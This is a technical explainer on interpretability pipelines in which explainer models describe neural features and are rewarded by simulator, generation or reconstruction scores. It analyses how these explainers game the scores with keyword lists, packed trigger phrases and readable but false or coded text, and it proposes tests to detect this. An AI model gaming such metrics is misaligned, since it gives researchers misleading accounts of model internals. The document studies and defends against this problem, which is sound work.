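# How explainer models game simulation scores: keyword lists, catch-all phrasing and padded length

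## Training an explainer on a simulator's score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into long lists of numbers as it passes through the layers of the network. These numbers are the model's activations. Interpretability researchers want to know what the activations represent, and they usually study features. A feature is any quantity inside the model that takes one value on each token. A single neuron is a feature, and so is each direction found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. If a feature is high on the tokens Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a fair description is "city names", as Li, Guo and colleagues suggest in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026).

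Models contain far too many features for people to describe by hand. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons in one type of layer. Researchers therefore have a second language model, the explainer, write the descriptions. A third model, the simulator, receives a description together with some text and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores. Scoring doesn't require a person to read the description, so it is practical to train the explainer on the score. However, this training rewards any wording that improves the simulator's predictions, whether or not a person could learn anything from it.

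### One pipeline from start to finish

In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 of those neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, which used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. The new pipeline replaces GPT-4 with smaller models and selects each description from many candidates.

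The researchers first split a large body of chat logs and web pages into training, validation and test sets. For each neuron, they collected the training excerpts on which it reached its most extreme values. Neurons in this model can take positive or negative values, so each got two sets of excerpts and two descriptions.

The explainer, at first an ordinary GPT-4o-mini, received 10 to 20 of these excerpts with the strongly activating tokens marked, plus one worked example, and wrote a description. The researchers repeated this k times per neuron, varying the excerpts and the worked example so that the candidate descriptions would differ. The five candidates printed for one neuron score between 0.01 and 0.86, and the highest-scoring one is a list of word fragments.

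Every candidate then went to the simulator, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to output a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. The test used 25 excerpts from the validation part, the 20 with the highest activations and 5 picked at random. The random excerpts penalize overly broad descriptions, because a description that makes the simulator predict activation everywhere will do passably on the top excerpts but badly on the random ones.

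Choi and colleagues trained the simulator in two rounds. In the first, they paired excerpts with randomly chosen candidates. In the second, they used only the candidates that the first-round simulator had ranked best, so the simulator's training already leaned towards the kind of text that scores well.

Finally, the researchers sampled 50 descriptions per neuron for 2,000 neurons, kept the highest-scoring description of each, and fine-tuned the explainer on those. They used the fine-tuned explainer to write the released database, sampling it 25 times per neuron, at about 4.6 cents a neuron. A third explainer, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on descriptions of 8,000 neurons from that database, scored slightly higher still.

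On fresh test excerpts for 100 neurons, the explainer's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The explainer's descriptions also scored higher when a second simulator was used. The expert could see the validation score and revise, but tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The extra attempts may account for some of the gap.

### What the score measures

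The simulation score is a Pearson correlation. Pool all tokens from the 25 excerpts, write p for the simulator's prediction on a token and a for the real activation, and let p̄ and ā be their averages. Then

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / sqrt( Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(a − ā)² )

The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means the predictions have no linear relationship with the activations. It measures only how closely the predictions rise and fall with the activations, so a simulator that predicts 2 wherever the true activation is 8 and 0 wherever it is 0 gets a perfect 1.

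The formula becomes easier to reason with if activations are simply on or off. Each token then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, predicted on and really on), false positives (FP, predicted on but off), false negatives (FN, predicted off but on) and true negatives (TN). With N tokens in all, the average of p is (TP + FP)/N, the average of a is (TP + FN)/N, and the average of their product is TP/N. Put these into the formula, multiply out, and N cancels:

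r = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / sqrt( (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) )

In an example with 1,000 tokens, the feature is active on 20, and a description leads the simulator to mark 25 tokens, 15 of them correctly. So TP = 15, FP = 10, FN = 5 and TN = 970. The numerator is 15 × 970 − 10 × 5 = 14,500. The denominator is the square root of 25 × 20 × 980 × 975, about 21,858. The score is 0.66.

Accuracy would be useless here because the simulator is right on 98.5% of tokens, while marking nothing would be right on 98%. When inactive tokens vastly outnumber active ones, the correlation is close to sqrt(precision × recall), where precision is the share of marked tokens that are active and recall is the share of active tokens that are marked. In the example, this gives sqrt(0.60 × 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

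An explainer can therefore raise its score by catching more of the active tokens or by raising fewer false alarms. Suppose an addition to the description recovers three of the five missed tokens without adding false alarms. The score rises from 0.66 to 0.76, whether the addition is a better concept or just a list of those three tokens.

### Why picking the best of k is already training pressure

Sampling 50 descriptions and keeping the one with the highest score affects the text in much the same way as reinforcement learning, even though the explainer's weights do not change during sampling. Suppose a habit of wording appears in 5% of samples and always outscores samples without it. At least one of the 50 samples will contain it 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so it will appear in 92% of the winning descriptions, which are the training data for the next explainer. Transluce went through this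 cycle twice.

Choi and colleagues averaged the best score among k samples over 2,000 random neurons and found that it follows a power law in k, rising fast at first and then flattening towards a ceiling. A curve fitted on k up to 25 correctly predicted the averages up to k = 50. Fine-tuning the explainer on the highest-scoring explanations raised the whole curve. The new explainer needed 50 samples to match the score the old one reached with 150, and its fitted ceiling was higher. The curve would look the same whether the fine-tuned explainer had learned to find better concepts or had learned what the simulator responds to.

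Transluce checked how much of the best candidate's score was due to luck. The best of many candidates wins partly because it happens to suit the 25 validation excerpts, so its score should drop on new ones. On 100 neurons, with k = 25, the scores on the validation and new excerpts differed by only 0.04 on average. This suggests that the choice of excerpts mattered little, but it doesn't test whether candidates exploit the simulator, because the same simulator produced both scores and wording that exploits it would do equally well on either set.

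Li and colleagues adopted this score to define an explainer's target for each feature as the description whose simulated activations correlate best with the real ones. They then tested explainers on held-out sparse autoencoder features. Their best explainer averaged 0.456, while the reference labels for those features, from the public database Neuronpedia, averaged 0.433. The explainer scored higher even though it had learned from labels of the same kind. Perhaps its descriptions were more accurate, but the correlation alone cannot settle whether they were.

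### Rewarding the activation that generated text reaches

An explainer can also be trained on a generation score, which doesn't use a simulator. A language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the score measures how strongly the feature activates when the model under study processes them. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this reward in *SAEExplainer*. A generator model wrote several texts for each candidate description, and the reward was the highest activation across those texts.

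Their explainer first went through a warm start, which is supervised training on existing readable descriptions before any reward applies; here the descriptions came from Neuronpedia. Preference training followed. In preference training, a model sees pairs of outputs with one marked as better, and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the other. He and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which for a winner w and a loser l minimises

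−log σ( β·[ log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l) ] )

π is the probability the explainer currently gives a description, π₀ is the probability a frozen earlier copy gives it, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β controls how close training keeps the explainer to the earlier copy.

This loss uses only the order of the two candidates, not the distance between them, so a pair separated by noise would count as much as a pair separated by a real difference. The researchers therefore dropped features whose best candidate stayed below a minimum activation or whose candidates all scored alike. They chose as the loser the strongest candidate that still trailed the winner by a set margin, which tends to be a description that sounds plausible but fails. They ran two rounds and used the explainer from the first to produce the pairs for the second.

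Because the reward is a maximum, one text that strongly activates the feature is enough to make it high. If the feature responds to city names and the description says only "Paris", the generator writes about Paris, the feature activates, and the reward is high even though the description misses Tokyo and every other city. The simulation score balances precision against recall, but this reward has no term for the cases a description leaves out.

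### Rewarding reconstruction

The third reward applies to a whole activation rather than a single feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it to train a pair of models that together form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The activation verbalizer, which serves as the explainer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The activation reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

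Write h for the original activation, z for the text and AR(z) for the rebuilt version. The explainer's reward is minus the squared distance between the two:

reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. This is why the reward in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is 0 for a perfect match, −2 for a vector at right angles and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

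To compare runs, researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the reconstructions' average squared error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Always predicting the mean gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared error is 0.24 and the average squared distance is 0.8, FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

The explainer learns by reinforcement learning. It samples descriptions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce descriptions like those that scored higher. The reconstructor learns at the same time, by regression on the text the explainer produces. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this method to the open model Qwen3-8B, sampling eight descriptions per activation and comparing each with the other seven.

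Unlike Transluce's simulator, which stayed fixed while the researchers selected and trained on its scores, the reader of the descriptions here adapts to the writer, so the two could in principle settle on a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. Two measures counter this. The first is a warm start on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The second is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the explainer's choice of words drifts away from a reference model. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), that reference model is the explainer as it stood after the warm start. FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

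### What makes a description degenerate

All three rewards test whether another model can produce the right numbers from the text, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the text describes the feature or activation. A description is degenerate, and the explainer has hacked the reward, when the text raises the score without giving a reader a rule that applies to new cases. For example, "Tokyo, NYC, Paris" may score better than "city names" on excerpts where those three cities recur, but only "city names" lets a reader predict what happens on Lagos.

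An explainer can earn a high reward even when its explanations are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers started an NLA on implausible claims. After training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard one. The reconstructor needs text that distinguishes one activation from another, and false statements can do that if the explainer uses them consistently. *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, an interim report on an explainer trained for reconstruction, describes a milder version of the problem. The explainer's outputs were often plausible, but they were mostly guesses about the surrounding text and described the activation itself poorly.

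The definition doesn't depend on a description's form, which matters for lists because some features respond to only a handful of tokens. If a feature activates on Tokyo, NYC and Paris but not on Lagos, Lima or any other city, the correct description is the list, not "city names", because a reader can use the list to predict every new case. A filter that rejects all lists would push the explainer towards inventing concepts for such features, so the test has to be whether the description is accurate for triggers that the explainer did not see.

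### How large a gain has to be

One should check that an increase in score is real before asking whether it is a hack. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) changed one part of a scoring pipeline at a time and measured how the scores of sparse autoencoder features changed in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The table gives the simulation scores for Pythia. The last column is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score from run to run, and a value around zero means that a feature's score in one run does not help predict its score in another.

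| What changed between runs | Range of mean score | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts drawn from one corpus (5 draws) | −0.12 to 0.52 | −0.02 |
| Corpus (4 corpora) | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Explainer (2 models) | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Wording (original and 3 paraphrases) | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.86 |

The choice of excerpts affects the score far more than anything else. For feature 2208, all five draws of excerpts led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Changing the explainer barely affected the average score, though it changed which features appeared well described.

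The draws' mean scores differ by more than 0.6, although chance variation in the excerpts should mostly average out over about 240 features, leaving an uncertainty of around 0.02 in the mean. The five draws also rank in the same order on both models, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Something common to all features within a draw probably affected the scores, perhaps the order in which the prompt listed the texts. Under the printed simulation prompt, the simulator also gives one number per text, although the paper describes the score as token by token. A correlation over ten texts has a standard deviation of about 0.33 even when there is no real relationship. Transluce pooled up to 95 tokens from each of 25 excerpts, so its scores should be much steadier, and the swing of 0.6 should not be assumed to apply to them.

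The paraphrase row is the more useful one for judging a trained explainer because it holds the excerpts fixed and changes only the words. Rewording with the meaning kept moved the Pythia average by up to 0.04. Transluce's score also dropped by 0.04 from validation to test excerpts. The two numbers come from different pipelines and agree partly by chance, but they suggest that an average gain below roughly 0.04 may come only from phrasing or selection, even when both sets of explanations are scored on the same features and excerpts with the same simulator. The explainer of Li and colleagues beat its reference labels by 0.02, which is below that threshold, although the difference was statistically significant. The 0.06 gap between Transluce's explainer and the human expert is slightly above it.

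If the two sides of a comparison use different excerpts, no fixed threshold is adequate. Van der Ben and colleagues advise rerunning the evaluation on several independent draws and treating the scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation falls below 0.5. For a training run, this means setting aside several sets of excerpts that are never used to compute the reward, scoring the explainer on each set before and after training, and counting a gain only if it appears on every set.

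## Recognising keyword lists and token enumeration

A description can raise the simulation score on every set of excerpts just by listing trigger tokens, the tokens on which the feature activates. Separate draws from one corpus share many common trigger tokens, so a description that names them will score well on every draw. Testing on new excerpts helps rule out a gain due to chance, but it exposes a keyword list only if the excerpts also contain trigger tokens missing from the list.

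### How a list outscores the right answer

Take a feature that responds to river names, and a validation text of 100 tokens, 10 of which activate it. One candidate description is a keyword list copied from the training excerpts: "Nile, Thames, Danube, Rhine" and so on. With this list the simulator marks 8 of the 10 active tokens and raises no false alarms. The other candidate is "names of rivers", which is exactly right. The simulator applies it imperfectly, though, and catches 9 of the names but also marks 4 inactive tokens, perhaps lakes and canals. With the correlation formula for on-off activations, the scores are

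list: (8 × 90 − 0 × 2) / sqrt(8 × 10 × 90 × 92) = 720 / 814 ≈ 0.88

concept: (9 × 86 − 4 × 1) / sqrt(13 × 10 × 90 × 87) = 770 / 1,009 ≈ 0.76

An explainer rewarded on this text would learn to write the list.

The list wins because the simulator makes mistakes with the concept. With a perfect simulator, "names of rivers" would score 1. If the simulator still identified 9 names but raised only one false alarm, the concept would score 0.889 and beat the list's 0.885. With two false alarms it would still lose, at 0.84. Matching a listed word is easier for the simulator than applying a concept, so training an explainer against a weak simulator favours lists more than training it against a strong one.

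The list must also cover enough of the triggers. If it causes no false alarms, it beats the concept's 0.76 when it includes at least 7 of the 10 active tokens, and roughly ties at 6. Coverage may well be that high in practice, because pipelines mostly score excerpts with the strongest activations, and a few common words can account for most of those. If a rare river appears in one of every 200 top excerpts, a validation set with 20 top excerpts will include it less than 10% of the time, so leaving it off the list rarely lowers the score.

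On a new text with mostly rarer river names, the list catches 2 of the 10 names and its score falls to 180/420 ≈ 0.43. The concept description still catches 9, with 4 false alarms, and stays at 0.76. This assumes that the simulator recognises the rarer names. A small model may fail to identify the Vychegda as a river, and then the concept description's score would drop too, even though the description is no less accurate.

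### Scoring on unseen triggers

The example suggests a test that scores the description on fresh text, leaving out the trigger tokens already seen in the training excerpts. These are all the tokens that activated the feature in the excerpts the explainer read. If the description won a best-of-k selection, the test also leaves out the triggers from the excerpts that decided the selection. Counting these tokens as inactive instead would penalise a description for being right about them. In the river example, the test removes the two names on the list and leaves 98 tokens, 8 of them active.

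| Text scored | Description | Triggers caught | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation text | List | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Validation text | Concept | 9 of 10 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Fresh text, rarer rivers | List | 2 of 10 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Fresh text, rarer rivers | Concept | 9 of 10 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Fresh text, unseen triggers only | List | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh text, unseen triggers only | Concept | 7 of 8 | 4 | 0.72 |

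When the explanation is a keyword list, the simulator marks nothing in the unseen-trigger test, so the formula gives 0/0, which should count as zero. An explanation that states the concept loses only 0.04.

The test can be unreliable if it counts variants of the same word as new triggers or uses too few unseen triggers. "Rhine" with a leading space, "Rhine" without one and "rhine" can all be different tokens to a language model, so one should strip spaces and ignore case before deciding which triggers are new. With 8 unseen triggers, the share caught has a standard error of about 0.12, which is too large to compare two decent descriptions reliably. With about 50, the standard error falls below 0.05.

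A list that scores zero can still be correct. If a large fresh corpus contains almost no triggers outside the list, the list is complete and there is nothing left to test. It therefore helps to report how much of the feature's total activation falls on unlisted tokens. In the fresh river text that would be 8 tokens out of 10, so the list has missed some triggers.

Rare triggers can be hard to find in ordinary text, but Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show two ways to get them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that matched the description, put each into a sentence and recorded whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the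 neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text matched the description.

The neurons activated on 64% of the examples that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples that activated them matched the descriptions. Their simulation scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines the two percentages. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, but a score of 0.95 was still no better evidence of an accurate description than a score of 0.8.

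A keyword list would do well on the half of this test in which GPT-3.5 writes new examples, because the model could only repeat the listed words. The other half, the corpus search, would expose the list, since most activating text would contain words that aren't on it. Anyone who adapts the method to look for lists should therefore report the two percentages separately.

Some descriptions had the opposite error, naming a concept when a list would have been more accurate. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on Wednesday but not on Thursday. Another, described as a neuron for reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" but not on "herself". Huang and colleagues explain how a description can be too broad and still score well. Suppose a neuron activates on "2000" but its description covers both 2000 and 2001. The score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random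 excerpts. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

### The "ab" neuron

Choi and colleagues print five candidate descriptions for one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, together with their simulation scores.

| Candidate, slightly shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
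| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Specific delimited terms, mostly technical or context-specific | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The best-scoring candidate is a bare keyword list, and Transluce's pipeline would select it and could pass it on as training data for the next explainer. The four excerpts printed with the candidates suggest that the list is not a hack, although it looks like one. They contain "ABLE" in an English legal notice, "NOTABUG" in a software bug report, "stabilito" in an Italian sentence and "наборов" in a Russian one. The words have no meaning in common, but all contain the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalent. The neuron seems to respond to spelling, in which case there is no concept for the explainer to find.

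The list doesn't include that rule, so readers have to work out that "ab" matters, that case doesn't, and that the pattern extends to another alphabet. Two entries, "aty" and "EB", don't fit the rule. Either they are mistakes that barely lower the score on 25 excerpts, or the neuron responds to something broader than "ab". The unseen-trigger test could settle this. If the rule is right, fragments like "fab", "hab" and "раб" should activate the neuron. If "eb" and "ob" activate it too, the rule needs to be broader.

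"Fragments containing the letters ab, in any case or alphabet" would be a better description for a person, but it might well score lower than a list of the fragments. Language models read text as tokens, without direct access to the letters in them. When Huang and colleagues built their test sentences, most of GPT-3.5's mistakes were on descriptions about spelling. A simulator with the same weakness would follow a list of fragments more reliably than a spelling rule, so the list would score higher even when the explainer had found the rule. Huang and colleagues handled such descriptions with a short program that checks whether a string matches the pattern. A program can likewise mark every token containing "ab", and one can correlate its marks with the real activations.

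Another neuron shows how much clearer a stated rule is. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) compares five ways of prompting an explainer. For a neuron that responds to the fragment "amy", the two highest-rated descriptions, at 4.6, both identified the fragment and where it occurs, for instance "the partial word 'amy', regardless of the context". A description that invented a concept, "adjectives related to texture", presumably based on words like "creamy" and "foamy", was rated 2.6. The good descriptions are all about a single token, but a reader can still use them to predict how the neuron will respond to a new word.

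Many descriptions combine a concept with a list. For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning vocabulary, Transluce's explainer wrote "technical terms related to reinforcement learning" and added three quoted examples, scoring 0.83. The human expert's description, which scored 0.74, named the same topic and then listed seven items, including "RL", "policy" and "converge". The expert could see the validation score while revising, so the score may have rewarded listing there too. The presence of examples isn't enough to identify a hack. Scoring the concept and the examples separately, on unseen triggers, is more informative. If the concept alone scores about as well as the whole description, the examples are harmless illustration, but if it scores near zero, the description's score came from the list.

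### How far tokens alone can go

The simplest baseline to compare a description against is a lookup table. It stores the feature's average activation on each token in the vocabulary and predicts that average whenever the token appears again, regardless of context. If the table is built from enough text, no keyword list can do better, because no other prediction based on the current token alone correlates better with the activations. A description that beats the table on the same text must therefore convey something about context.

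Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) included token baselines when they introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), they compared GPT-4's ordinary descriptions with a per-token lookup table and with descriptions that GPT-4 wrote after seeing only the table's top entries. Another baseline predicted activations from the model's weights for each token. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, found many non-trivial neurons, including some for similes, by looking at how they differed from the token baselines. A simile depends on the surrounding words, so a lookup table should predict a simile neuron's activations poorly.

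*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used no written descriptions and instead turned each neuron of a six-layer model into a graph of trigger tokens and the earlier words that each trigger needs. One neuron activates on "except", but only after certain words, such as "everyone". Each graph was built from 10 of the neuron's 20 strongest excerpts and tested on the other 10. The graphs predicted activations better than a baseline lookup table, even though the same triggers are likely to recur across a neuron's strongest excerpts, where a table should do well. Context therefore mattered for enough of these neurons to affect the average result. A keyword list for the "except" neuron would include the right token but mislead a reader about most of its occurrences.

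Two tables are more useful than one when training an explainer. One is built only from the excerpts the explainer read and shows what copying could achieve, while the other is built from a large corpus and shows what a complete list could achieve. If the explainer scores high where the small table's tokens recur and low where they don't, it is probably copying. An explainer that beats the large table has described context that no list of tokens could capture.

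### High scores from untrained networks

Single-token features are easy to describe, so they can raise an explainer's average score without showing that it can describe anything harder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Llama-3.1-70B then described 100 features from each autoencoder and judged the descriptions.

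The judge received a description and texts with some tokens marked, and decided whether the feature activates on those tokens, a simpler task than simulation. Heap and colleagues chose it because it takes much less compute than simulation and earlier work had found that the two scores correlate. In the largest model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped. A control in which each token got a new random input vector every time it appeared scored near chance, so the judge wasn't simply approving everything. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low.

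The explanation seems to lie in the kind of feature. Even with random weights, a network gives the token "small" much the same internal pattern each time it appears, and an autoencoder can pick that pattern out. Heap and colleagues measured how concentrated a feature is on particular tokens by its entropy,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, counted over its strongest excerpts. A feature that activates only on "small" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to ten river names has an entropy of log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits.

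Features from the random networks tended to have low entropy at every depth, while entropy in the trained networks rose from layer to layer. In the random networks, features spread over more tokens also had worse descriptions. The trained network had some features with both high entropy and high scores, whose descriptions fitted many different tokens. An explainer has to find a concept to describe these features, and an average over all features doesn't show them.

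The paper's examples also show explainers describing a concept when naming a token would be enough. One feature from an untrained network with random weights activated on "trainers" in all three printed excerpts, which were about tennis coaches, equipment for practising medical tasks, and shoes. Its description began with "nouns denoting people who train others". A feature from another random network activated on "small" in all three of its excerpts, and its description included "adjectives describing size". Nothing in the excerpts suggests that "large" would activate it, and an untrained network has not learned that the two words are related.

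OpenAI had noticed something similar in its own results, calling most of its well-explained neurons "not very interesting" in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the web announcement of its 2023 work.

One should therefore sort features by entropy before comparing explainers and report scores for low-entropy and high-entropy features separately. When a feature's entropy is near zero, the expected description is a token, so an explainer that gains only on those features has probably just become better at naming tokens. Lists given for high-entropy features should be checked with the unseen-trigger test. The mix of features also affects training. If most features in the training set respond to a single token, most of the reward will come from naming tokens, and the explainer could learn to do so even for features where it is wrong. That is a guess, but it is easy to check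 by training on two sets with different mixes.

### Evidence from a trained explainer

A limited search found no published reinforcement learning run on a simulation score that reports a drift towards keyword lists. The "ab" neuron shows that such a score can favour a list when used to pick among samples, and the river example shows why we should expect a trained explainer to produce lists too, but neither is a training run. Keyword stuffing is a familiar way to cheat other automatic scores. *U-Space* (2026) uses 100 pairs from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that matches responses that game a stated metric with honest responses to the same task. The 33 cheating methods in those pairs include keyword stuffing and padded lists. Because the dataset supplies the cheating responses, it does not show whether an explainer would discover them through training.

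The closest thing to direct evidence is SAEExplainer, the preference-trained explainer of He and colleagues, though its reward is a generation score. It also receives no excerpts, unlike Transluce's explainer. Instead, the researchers insert the feature's direction into the explainer's own activations, at the position of a placeholder word in the prompt, and ask for a description. Any trigger tokens it names therefore come from what it has learned about the direction.

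He et al. sampled 6 candidate descriptions per feature and had a generator model write 4 texts of 15 to 30 words for each description. They used the highest activation as the reward. In most cases, they used the same features in both rounds of preference training.

The researchers then tested the explainer on 300 new features in each of six layers. In the table, generation accuracy is the share of ten new texts, written from the description, that push the feature above half of its recorded maximum. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature inside the model and have the model generate text. A judge compares that text with text from two randomly chosen features and picks the one that fits the description, so guessing would give 33%. GPT-4o-mini wrote Neuronpedia's standard labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the site's Claude labels.

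| Model and layer | Generation accuracy: Neuronpedia | Claude | SAEExplainer | Output score: Neuronpedia | Claude | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 46.1 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 54.5 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 69.3 | 71.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 69.0 | 73.3 | 77.0 |
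| Gemma-2-27B, 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 62.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 26.6 | 33.0 | 39.3 | 38.3 |

The explainer's labels score much higher than the standard labels it was trained on for the warm start. Their lead over Claude's labels is smaller, at under 3 points of generation accuracy on both Llama layers. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, no set of labels does much better than guessing on the output score.

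Generation accuracy closely resembles the reward because both procedures turn the description into text and measure activation. He and colleagues used a different prompt for the evaluation, which rules out overfitting to the exact wording of the training prompt, but a description that names one trigger out of fifty could still score 100%. The output score is more independent of the reward because it concerns what the feature does to the model's writing. However, the judge's instructions mention the literal words of the description as something to look for, so naming the right tokens also helps the output score.

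The researchers also report an input score, which measures whether texts that a generator writes to activate the feature do so more strongly than unrelated ones. They prompt the generator to use the words from the description and not to generalise, which strongly favours keyword lists. Only a small human evaluation used real activating texts, and SAEExplainer did better there too. None of the automatic measures would show that a description had left out most of a feature's triggers.

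### Why a maximum favours naming many triggers

Suppose the explainer is unsure what activates a feature and has five guesses, each with an independent 20% chance of being a strong trigger. If the description contains one guess, all four texts use it and the chance of a high reward is 20%. If the description lists several and each text uses a different one, the chance that at least one text succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Failed texts don't lower the reward, because only the maximum counts.

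Replacing the maximum with the average over the four texts would remove this incentive only if the generator put one guess in each text. Each text would then succeed 20% of the time, whether the description held one guess or five. If the generator instead puts all five guesses into every text, each text succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the average rises just as much as the maximum. Texts of up to 30 words have room for all five. The generation accuracy in the table is also a kind of average, taken over ten texts, so it would also reward descriptions that make the generator put many guesses into each text.

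Packing a sentence with related triggers may raise the reward even when the explainer has found the right trigger. The reward grows with the size of the activation, and the activation on a token depends on the words before it, so a packed sentence could activate a feature more strongly than ordinary text does.

### Dart, "Hates" and activations above the recorded maximum

He and colleagues report two cases in which the generated text activated the feature more strongly than Neuronpedia's recorded maximum. The first is a feature in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Neuronpedia's label was about coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's description lists the Dart programming language, its core library, a file from the Flutter toolkit, the "Zone" class, "async" and "Future". The text written from that description includes all six in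 one sentence and produces an activation of 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6.

The second example is a feature in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5 labelled it for Neuronpedia as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", and the text generated from that label also scored zero. SAEExplainer described the feature as film titles that include the word "Hates". The sentence generated from that description lists three invented titles containing "Hates" and reaches 12.4, more than four times the recorded maximum of 3.0.

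He and colleagues read both cases as a gain in precision. They think the explainer found the exact trigger while the other labels were too broad or wrong, and that the activations above the recorded maximum confirm this. The zeros are indeed strong evidence against the rival labels. If a feature stays inactive on a text full of verbs like "checks" and "signs", it doesn't respond to such verbs in general.

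The high activations are weaker evidence, because packing a text with key terms would produce them too. No ordinary sentence about Dart mentions six of its technical terms, and few people write "Hates" three times in 24 words. The recorded maximum is also only the highest value in the text Neuronpedia ran through the model, so a text made to order might exceed it even if the description is only adequate. An explainer that had learned what makes the generator write extreme text would probably get the same numbers.

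Simpler texts can distinguish the two readings. For the Dart feature, one could write plain Dart code that contains none of the six named terms, and then texts that contain one term each. If the plain code activates the feature, the feature responds to the Dart language and the named terms are examples. If only the text with "Zone" does, the feature responds to that word and the description needn't mention Dart. For the "Hates" feature, one could try "My brother hates mushrooms", a capitalised "Hates" in a newspaper headline, and film titles built around "Loves". According to the description, the feature needs both the word and a film title, but the printed example can't show whether the film title matters because the word appears in one all three times.

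My guess would be beside the point here, since either feature takes only a few minutes to test.

### More candidates, narrower descriptions

He and colleagues also varied the number of candidate descriptions per feature, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B. With each increase, from 2 to 6 to 10, generation accuracy rose and the output score fell. The gap in activation between texts written to trigger the feature and unrelated texts was largest at 6 candidates, the number they used for all other experiments. They conclude that optimising for maximum activation sacrifices broader meaning, because with more candidates to choose from, the selected description tends to be narrower and built around specific trigger words.

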